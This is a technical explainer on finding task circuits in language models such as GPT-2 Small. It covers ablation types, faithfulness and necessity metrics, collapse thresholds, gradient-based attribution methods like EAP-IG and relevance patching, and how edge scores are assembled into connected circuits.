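# Extracting task circuits from language models, and the size below which they stop working

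## What is a task circuit, and what does it mean to shrink a model to one?

A task circuit is a sub-network of a language model that carries out one narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained neural networks perform. To shrink a model to a circuit, researchers rank its parts by how much they matter to the task, keep the highest-ranked ones, disable the rest and measure how well the model still performs. Often the model can still do the task after losing most of its parts, but then fails after a small further cut. How to interpret that drop depends on how the researchers define a part, disable it and score the result.

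### The transformer as a graph

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the field's standard test model. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is only the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

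Two kinds of component read from the stream and write to it. An attention head moves information between tokens. It compares a query vector, computed from the token at the receiving end, with key vectors computed from that token and the earlier ones, and the better the match, the more of the source token's value vector it carries over. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, passes each entry through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is an MLP neuron. Leaving out normalisation steps, one layer of GPT-2 Small is two additions:

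x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Here x is the incoming stream, each h is the output of one of the layer's twelve heads, and m is the output of its MLP block. The model has twelve such layers, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from these logits.

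Components only add to the stream, so what one writes stays there unless a later one cancels it. A head in the tenth layer can therefore read directly what a head in the third layer wrote. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) represents these connections as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks. The input to each node is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, and an edge runs from each writer to each later reader. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 end at heads, 1,014 at MLP blocks and 157 at the logits. The number is so large because each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value). A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges.

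### A task, and a circuit that people found by hand

Hanna and colleagues define a task as a set of paired prompts, clean and corrupted, together with a metric. In the standard example, indirect object identification, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". Their corrupted version replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 clean prompts of this kind, with the model preferring the correct name in 99.3 percent of them. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable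 as "John".

The corrupted prompt helps define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that if the corruption replaces one of the names in the sentence with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. Swapping the roles of the two names instead keeps both in the prompt and isolates the parts of the model that track which name occurs twice.

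Wang and colleagues also worked out, head by head, how GPT-2 Small does the task. The circuit is old and the model is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still compare later work with it. Wang and colleagues traced influence backwards from the logits with path patching, which replaces activations along chosen routes through the network. The circuit implements a short algorithm that lists the names so far, removes any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and write to the residual stream that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes three Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

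The circuit has four more classes, for a total of 26 heads in seven classes. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads provide a second route for the repetition signal. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct answer less likely, which may reduce confident mistakes. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads do little to copy the name until the regular Name Mover Heads fail.

Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in place. Disabling any single block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The 26 heads were therefore the part of the attention mechanism that had to keep working while the rest of the network still ran, not a small model that could work on its own.

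### Three ways to switch a part off

Ablating a part of the model means replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the part's average output over a reference set of prompts, and interchange ablation with the part's output on the corrupted prompt.

Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary. Later components may rely on a part's average output as a constant, so setting that output to zero can disrupt them even when the part does nothing for the task. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average removes information that varies between prompts (which name, and where) while keeping what they share (that a name should come next). Interchange ablation has a similar effect. It also lets a researcher choose exactly which property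 differs between the two prompts, an advantage that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

The choice of ablation can determine which edges belong to the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this on a tiny transformer that was compiled from code instead of trained, so its program is known. At each position it outputs the proportion of x's so far. The only useful information one of its edges carries is the token's position, which is the same for every input. Interchange ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out of the circuit, but zero ablation erases it, so the edge must be kept. Both circuits are correct for the same model and the same prompts. Similarly, in the names task, Miller and colleagues advise zero ablation if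 the circuit should include the machinery that makes the model output a name in the first place, and mean ablation if it shouldn't.

None of the three operations makes the model smaller by itself, so most of this literature only simulates shrinking a model to a circuit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that an ablated component stays in memory, and that the extra code that overwrites its output slows the model down. Zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, and mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a constant. Interchange ablation has no such equivalent, because the values it needs come from running the full model on another prompt.

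### Faithfulness

Faithfulness states how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full score − fully ablated score)

Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 3.6, the model with every part ablated has 0.1, and the circuit alone has 3.1. Faithfulness is then (3.1 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 3.0 / 3.5, or about 0.86. A value of 0 means the circuit has the same logit difference as the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. The value can also exceed 1. For instance, a circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers may predict "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

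The fully ablated score usually gets too little attention, even though it affects the final fraction. If the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of Mary and John, the fully ablated model prefers John about as strongly as the intact one prefers Mary, so its score is near −3.6. The same circuit score of 3.1 then gives 6.7 / 7.2, or 0.93. Wang and colleagues subtracted no baseline. They reported a gap of 0.46 between circuit and model, which is 13 percent of the model's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87 percent of full performance. The 93 and 87 percent figures are therefore on different scales.

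### Keeping only the circuit, or removing only the circuit

Faithfulness comes from an experiment that keeps the circuit and ablates the rest. It tests sufficiency, whether the circuit does the task alone. The reverse experiment ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, which tests necessity, whether the full model fails without it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, score the second experiment on the same scale and call the result "kill":

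kill = (full score − score with the circuit removed) / (full score − fully ablated score)

Suppose that removing the circuit from the example above leaves a logit difference of 2.9. Kill is then 0.7 / 3.5, or 0.2, even though the circuit's faithfulness is 0.86. Removing the circuit is the same run as keeping everything outside it, so kill equals 1 minus the faithfulness of the remainder, which here is 0.8. The circuit and the remainder are each nearly enough to do the task alone.

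Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between necessary and sufficient components. If an output needs both A and B, then A is necessary but not sufficient, so removing A breaks the output, but A alone doesn't produce it. If either A or B is enough, then A is sufficient but not necessary, so A alone produces the output, and removing A changes nothing. Real models contain both arrangements. In an example of the second, Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over.

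A removal experiment can also mislead when the task fails, because the cut may have damaged parts that many tasks share or simply reduced the model's capacity. To control for lost capacity, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare removing the circuit with removing a random set of parts, matched in number and type. They count only the extra damage from removing the circuit.

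The parts a method finds depend partly on which experiment it optimises. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own method, which learns a ranking of heads by ablating candidate circuits, with Matryoshka Attribution, which learns by ablating everything outside them. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution had the better faithfulness in eight, while their method had the better kill score in twelve.

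Some papers use "sufficient" for a third, weaker test, in which researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore the clean values of a few parts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the toy example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head followed by one neuron. Restoring only the neuron brings the answer back because its clean value already contains the head's contribution, but the neuron could not have done the task without the head.

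### The size curve, cliffs and collapse thresholds

A faithfulness score describes a circuit at one size, so to see what shrinking does, researchers repeat the measurement at many sizes. They plot performance against the retained share, the fraction of the model left un-ablated. Mueller and colleagues use ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. A cliff is a part of this curve where performance falls steeply over a small reduction in size. The collapse threshold is the smallest retained share at which performance stays within a stated tolerance of the full model's.

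The tolerance matters a good deal. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same text, one normally and one adversarially (against deliberately disturbed inputs). Both copies still solved more than 99 percent of the names prompts. Elimadi then ranked each copy's edges, kept the top-ranked ones, applied interchange ablation to the rest, and recorded the edge count at which each copy first reached each level of faithfulness.

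| Faithfulness required | Edges, ordinary copy | Edges, adversarial copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 (1.6%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 80% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 85% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 90% | 4,000 (12.3%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 95% | 16,000 (49.2%) | 2,000 (6.2%) |

The ordinary copy's threshold is 1.6 percent of the edges if a loss of 30 percent is acceptable, and 49 percent of the edges if the loss can be only 5 percent. Its sub-network is smaller than the other copy's when 70 percent must be kept, but eight times as large when 95 percent must be kept. Elimadi tested only certain edge counts, so each true threshold lies between the figure in the table and the next smaller count tested.

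Many studies require a circuit to keep at least 85 percent of the full model's performance. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that did this with 1 to 2 percent of the edges, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85 percent in each of four models. Using the same threshold makes studies easier to compare, but Elimadi's two copies look identical at 85 percent.

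A circuit's reported size depends as much on the unit being counted as on the tolerance. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so one percent of a model can mean two components or more than two thousand neurons. Benchmarks need a common measure to compare circuits made of different units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a public circuit-finding competition, describes one that counts a whole component as all its outgoing edges and a single neuron as a small fraction of them.

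The measured size of the hand-found circuit depends heavily on the unit used. Wang and colleagues put it at 1.1 percent, counting each head separately at each token position. Counted in whole heads, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144, or 18 percent. Deleting the other 118 heads but keeping the MLP blocks and embeddings would still leave about 81 percent of GPT-2 Small's parameters, because each MLP block holds as many parameters as 24 heads. A collapse threshold can therefore be interpreted only if its unit, ablation, metric and tolerance are given.

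## How does path attribution score the parts of a model for one task?

To measure performance at many circuit sizes, researchers need to score each part so they can decide the order in which to remove them. They can score a part directly by ablating it alone, running the model and recording the change in the metric. This takes one run per part, which is slow for a model with tens of thousands of edges. Path attribution uses gradients to estimate these changes in a handful of runs, regardless of the number of edges.

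### Patching one part at a time

The direct method is activation patching, which is interchange ablation applied to a single component. The replacement affects all later layers, and the resulting change in the metric is the component's score. If replacing a head's output lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 2.9, its score is −0.7. To score an edge, the researcher passes the corrupted value to one receiver and the clean value to all the others.

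Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that each patch needs its own forward pass (one run from input to logits). Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on a hundred prompt pairs would take more than three million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this would take too much compute, so they patched every edge only in a smaller model that completes Python documentation strings. A year later, Hanna and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 Small, but not in the two larger models they studied, which have 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters.

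### Patching a chosen route

A head can affect the logits directly or by changing what later heads do, and activation patching measures only the total effect. Wang and colleagues' path patching separates the two effects with four forward passes. The first two record every head's output, once on a prompt with three unrelated names and once on the original prompt. The third repeats the original prompt with every head held at its original value except one, the sender, which takes its value from the run with unrelated names. The MLP blocks recompute, and the researcher records the input that reaches a chosen receiver. Because the other heads are fixed, the sender cannot influence the receiver through them. The fourth pass runs the original prompt with only the receiver's input replaced by the recorded one.

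Wang and colleagues first used the logits as the receiver. Patching three heads, which they named Name Mover Heads, sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching two others, which they named Negative Name Mover Heads, raised it. They then repeated the experiment with the Name Mover Heads' queries as the receiver and found the four S-Inhibition Heads.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

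G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each route to the output. Labelling the occurrences gives

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether the route through both layers matters, a researcher sets x₃ to the corrupted input and leaves the other three clean. The number of routes doubles with every layer, so GPT-2 Small has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, even before splitting the attention layers into heads. Path patching is therefore better for testing a hypothesis about a few routes than for surveying the whole model.

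The method can also be a harsh test of an explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to the standard account of induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated sequence) in a two-layer model. The simplest version of the account explained 28.2 percent of the heads' effect on the loss, on a measure that counts deviations in either direction as errors. Adding routes through more of the first-layer heads raised this to 48.6 percent.

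In path attribution, a path is a line of inputs from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, whereas in path patching it is a route through the network.

### Every edge from one backward pass

Attribution patching replaces each of the patched runs with a linear estimate. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as some quantity changes, so the gradient times the size of the change estimates the effect. Consider an edge from a sender u to a receiver v, and write z_u and z′_u for the sender's output on the clean and corrupted prompts. Patching the edge adds z′_u − z_u to the receiver's input. To first order, the metric M then changes by

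score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇ᵥM

Here ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input, taken on the clean prompt. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the sender's output has only two entries and changes from (2, 1) to (0, 2), and the gradient is (0.4, −0.1). The score is then −2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.1), or −0.9. It is negative because corrupting the edge hurts the task. (Hanna and colleagues work with a loss, the metric times −1, which only flips the sign.)

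Syed and colleagues named this method edge attribution patching (EAP) and explained why it needs only one backward pass. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the metric back towards the input, computing the gradient at every component's input along the way. A receiver's input is a sum, so a small addition to it has the same effect whichever edge it arrives by, and all edges into one receiver share a gradient. GPT-2 Small has 157 senders (including the token embedding) and 445 receiving inputs. Two forward passes give the 157 differences, and one backward pass gives the 445 gradients. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is the dot product of a sender's difference and a receiving input's gradient.

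EAP's estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with true activation patching, edge by edge, in the documentation-string model. The fit was weak (R² = 0.27), and on average EAP put the effects at about twice their real size. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an earlier algorithm that actually patches the edges. A ranking can still be useful despite large errors if the important edges' scores are far enough from the rest. On the names task, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit scored beyond ±0.25.

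### When the gradient is flat

Inflated scores do less harm to a circuit than scores of zero for edges that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(a) is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The function equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Let the clean value be x = 2 and the corrupted value x = 0. The true change is f(0) − f(2) = −1. But f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. This is saturation: the input matters, but it is so far past the point where it stops mattering that a small nudge has no effect. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same failure in EAP, which underestimates an important edge if the loss is locally flat at the clean input.

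Taking the gradient at the corrupted end instead gives a slope of 1 and an estimate of −2, which is twice the true change. Neither end gives the right estimate, because the slope changes between them. Averaging the gradient over the interval fixes this. The slope is 1 at x = 0.25 and 0.75, and 0 at x = 1.25 and 1.75. The average is 0.5, so the estimate becomes (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is exact.

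Sundararajan and colleagues called the general method integrated gradients. It moves all of a model's inputs along a straight line from a baseline to their actual values, averages the gradient for each input, and multiplies that average by how far the input moved. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to the full change in the output, a property they named completeness. Any other smooth path between the two points also has this property if each gradient is multiplied by the movement at that point on the path. They argued for the straight line partly because, they claimed, only that path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from other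 sets of assumptions.

### EAP with integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues combined the two ideas in EAP-IG. Its score for an edge is

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here z and z′ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of steps.

1. Run the corrupted prompt and the clean prompt, and store the difference in every sender's output.
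2. Mix the two prompts' embeddings in m proportions, from mostly corrupted to fully clean. The prompts must have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model forward and backward on each mixture, and record the gradient at every receiver's input.
4. Average the m gradients for each receiver.
5. Multiply each sender's difference by each later receiver's average gradient to get the edge scores.
6. Average each edge's score over all prompt pairs.

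With m = 1, the only mixture is the clean prompt, and the method reduces to EAP. The sum always includes the clean end but never the corrupted one, so for small m it is biased towards the clean end. For the function above, m = 5 samples x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average slope is 0.4 and the estimate is −0.8, much closer to the true change of −1 than EAP's estimate of 0.

The gradient computation grows with the number of steps, m, not with the number of edges. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on one of the three tasks where they varied m, and anything above two worked about equally well. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps for other uses of integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer are enough here because a clean and a corrupted prompt are much closer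 together than a photograph and a black image, for example. They also tried averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends, and EAP-IG beat this on only one task in six. Much of the improvement over EAP may therefore come from not relying on the clean end alone.

EAP-IG also works with more metrics than EAP. KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, works for any task because it compares the patched model's whole output with the original's. It reaches its minimum, zero, when the two outputs are the same, so its gradient on the clean prompt is zero for every edge. EAP therefore gives every edge a score of zero, but EAP-IG can still score the edges because the gradients at its mixtures are usable.

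### The 2024 comparison

Hanna and colleagues scored every edge of GPT-2 Small on six tasks with EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching. They used each set of scores to build circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges, then measured the circuits' faithfulness with interchange ablation.

| Task | Example prompt | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, …" | EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6; activation patching soon exceeds 0.8 |
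| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | EAP and EAP-IG both exceed 0.8, but trail activation patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at all sizes |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP is completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG is far ahead |
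| Naming a category | "diamonds, and other" | At 2,000 edges EAP is halfway; EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement largely because it gave too low a score to the edge from the token embedding to the first MLP block, which almost every circuit in GPT-2 Small needs. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again matched or beat EAP. These models are old and small, and the comparison matters now mainly because it explains why EAP-IG became a standard method.

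Better approximation of activation patching explains only part of EAP-IG's gain over EAP. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the activation patching scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But the two methods had about the same average error, and over all edges EAP's ranking was closer to activation patching's. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most to a small circuit. On the category task, EAP-IG's circuit was more faithful than the ones from activation patching. Hanna and colleagues treat that result with caution, because a circuit can score well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

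### Changing the path

Later methods change one factor or another in the formula. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) change the path. They found that on the names task, the gradient stays close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight line. A contribution of zero is correct where the metric doesn't change, but with only five samples, two or three may land in these flat stretches, leaving few to measure the part where the metric does change.

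EAP-GP builds its path step by step, starting at the clean activation. At each step it computes the squared distance between the model's current output and its output for the corrupted activation, and moves in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. It averages the gradients at the points it visits. On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, Medium and XL, this improved faithfulness by up to 17.7 percent. However, EAP-GP does not guarantee completeness, meaning that its scores need not add up to the total change. On a curved path, completeness requires multiplying each gradient by the movement at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the overall difference between the two ends.

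### Replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the difference in a component's output but replaces the gradient with a multiplier from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output backwards in shares. The model runs forward as usual, but the backward pass holds constant the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input. Where two computed signals are multiplied together, each gets half of the gradient.

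The ratio is an average slope between zero and the current value. For GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLP blocks, an input of −1 gives an output of about −0.16, so the ratio is 0.16, but the local slope is negative, about −0.08. Across many layers, such irregularities in the local slope make gradients very noisy. Over 100 names prompts in GPT-2 Large, ordinary attribution patching scores for the MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching scores, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as EAP.

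Relevance patching does not fix every kind of saturation. For a ReLU, the ratio of output to input is the same as the slope, so in the example above relevance patching at x = 2 still gives 0. The S-Inhibition Heads in the names circuit act by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, but relevance patching holds attention weights constant, so this influence adds nothing to their scores. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw smaller gains for attention outputs than for MLP outputs, and suggest that attention needs a more careful choice of rules.

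In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues objected to relevance propagation because two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different scores. This is a serious fault if the question is which pixels mattered to a prediction. It is less serious for circuits, since a circuit is a claim about how a particular network computes its function. But the scores also depend on which rules the researcher picks and where the multiplier is taken. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take it on the original prompt, while Li and Subramani take it on the corrupted one. In the example function, one choice gives an estimate of 0 and the other gives −2.

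### Conductance

EAP-IG mixes two things that don't quite belong together. It collects gradients while the input moves gradually from corrupted to clean, but multiplies them by the sender's total change, as if the sender had moved at a steady rate. Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron*, applies the chain rule to what the internal unit really does along the way. If α runs from 0 at the corrupted input to 1 at the clean one, the conductance of a unit y is

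∫₀¹ (∂M/∂y) (dy/dα) dα

The first factor is the metric's sensitivity to the unit, and the second is the unit's rate of change at the same point on the path. Suppose a unit stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises to 1, while a later gate passes its output only during the first half. The unit never affects the metric, and its conductance is 0. Patching it on the clean prompt also changes nothing. But the average gradient is 0.5, so the EAP-IG formula gives −0.5. Conductance also satisfies completeness, meaning that the values for a full set of units separating input from output add up to the total change in the metric.

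### Where the remaining error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error of the linear estimate. If patching changes an activation by δ, then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, a measure of how quickly the gradient itself changes. The obvious suspect is the nonlinearity inside the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that this local curvature had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network, which was 2 to 66 times as large. Most of the error comes from how later layers respond, so a researcher can't spot an unreliable score by inspecting the component alone.

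They computed the missing term with an extra backward pass per head, and in a more accurate version repeated this at several points along the path. On the names task in GPT-2, the error on the five most important components fell from 18 percent of the range of true effects to 3 percent, about the same as with integrated gradients computed separately for each head. One head that Wang and colleagues had placed among the Previous Token Heads ranked 7th by activation patching, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after the correction. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B the error fell only from 53 to 49 percent. For a model of that size, integrated gradients for each head separately would take about 25 GPU-days per task. (EAP-IG avoids this cost by moving the whole input at once.)

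With errors this large, a fast, approximate score is safer for shortlisting components than for making the final selection. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) recommend using attribution patching to narrow down the candidates and then actually patching those. They identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, and gave a way to bound the probability that some are still missed.

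### How few neurons a task needs

Because the scores take little compute, they can be used to rank single neurons, which far outnumber attention heads. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. They scored the neurons on 300 prompt pairs, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average values and tested on 40 new pairs. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating those 200 brought the metric close to its fully ablated value. About 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two. The ablation covers only neurons, so the attention heads keep running, and the 200 neurons could not do the task by themselves.

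Many researchers had expected circuits made of neurons to be much larger than circuits made of learned features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices in earlier work. Researchers had often counted the entries of an MLP block's output as its neurons, although each entry mixes all the real neurons together. Using the real neurons instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier work had also used integrated gradients, and replacing them with relevance patching closed the rest of the gap between neurons and autoencoder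 features on MLP outputs.

Neurons also have the advantage of leaving no reconstruction error. An autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly, and the leftover error can matter. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, performance collapsed.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also tried two-step questions, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Here 257 neurons passed the score threshold. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer. Changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the scores find neurons with real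 effects, but it doesn't establish that the 23 neurons could answer the question alone, which would take a sufficiency test.

### What a score cannot show

An attribution score describes one part in an otherwise intact model. For example, the input to the same function f could be the sum of two components that each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either component alone leaves a sum of 1, so f stays at 1 and both activation patching scores are 0. Patching both lowers f to 0. Integrated gradients moves the two together and gives each a score of −0.5. For parts that back each other up, as the Name Mover Heads and their backups do, EAP-IG therefore measures something different from activation patching and doesn't just approximate it with less compute. Neither set of scores shows that the two parts are substitutes. Detecting that would require testing pairs, and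 GPT-2 Small has more than 500 million pairs of edges. Scores from the full model may also mislead once most of the model is removed, because the remaining parts then receive inputs unlike those on which they were scored.

Averaging over prompts removes further information. An edge that raises the metric by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average score of 0. Researchers sometimes want this cancellation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking which of two animals is bigger. If half of the prompts ask for the smaller one instead, the effects of parts that only favour common words cancel out, and the effects of parts that hold facts about animals remain. But averaging can also hide a mechanism that the model uses on only a few prompts.

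Like interchange ablation, path attribution misses parts whose output is the same on the original and corrupted prompts. Such a part scores zero whatever its gradient, so in the names task, the parts that make the model produce a name, regardless of which name, score close to zero. Arora and colleagues also ran a version without corrupted prompts, which measures each neuron against zero. This version can detect these parts, but it no longer isolates the one property that a pair of prompts was built to vary.

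Finally, the score depends on the metric. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) reports that the literature uses many variants of patching, with little consensus on which to use. Hanna and colleagues cite this paper as a reason to prefer the logit difference when a task has a single right answer, because a difference in probabilities can hide components that make that answer less likely.

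## How are the scores turned into a sub-network?

To find a circuit, researchers score every part of the model and then choose which parts to keep. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, point out that most earlier work focused on the scoring. The choice also needs care, because an edge can contribute only if other edges connect it to both the input and the logits.

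### Keeping the top n edges

The simplest procedure sorts the edges by score and keeps the n highest. Suppose a small model has these five edges:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| A → B | 0.9 |
| embedding → A | 0.8 |
| C → logits | 0.5 |
| embedding → C | 0.4 |
| B → logits | 0.1 |

B also feeds many other components, so each of its outgoing edges has a low score. With n = 3, the circuit consists of the first three edges and does nothing. The route through A stops at B. C receives only corrupted input, so it sends only corrupted output to the logits. Dropping the unconnected edges leaves an empty circuit.

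Hanna and colleagues avoided this by building the circuit backwards from the logits. Their greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. Here it picks C → logits and then embedding → C, which together make a working route. It then adds B → logits, but nothing in the circuit feeds B, so a final clean-up removes that edge.

Plain top-n selection can fail badly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares it with ACDC, which tests edges by ablating them. In models above 160 million parameters, the top EAP-IG edges kept only 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79 to 99 percent. Disconnected edges may account for much of that gap, though errors in the scores could also contribute.

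Selection also depends on whether the ranking uses the sign of each score. Ranking by signed score favours edges that help the right answer, while ranking by absolute value also admits edges that work against it, such as those from the Negative Name Mover Heads. The signs can be unreliable. When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1 percent of GPT-2 Small's edges on the names task were positive in some samples and negative in others. Their filter keeps only edges whose sign is consistent across resamples.

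They also replaced the greedy algorithm with an integer linear program, which searches for the connected set of at most k edges with the highest total score:

maximise Σₑ a(e)·xₑ, subject to Σₑ xₑ ≤ k

Here a(e) is an edge's score, and xₑ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. Further constraints require every component in use to have an incoming and an outgoing edge. In early experiments, Nikankin and colleagues found that this method gave much higher total scores than the greedy algorithm but hardly improved faithfulness. They attribute this to the gap between attribution scores and the edges' true importance.

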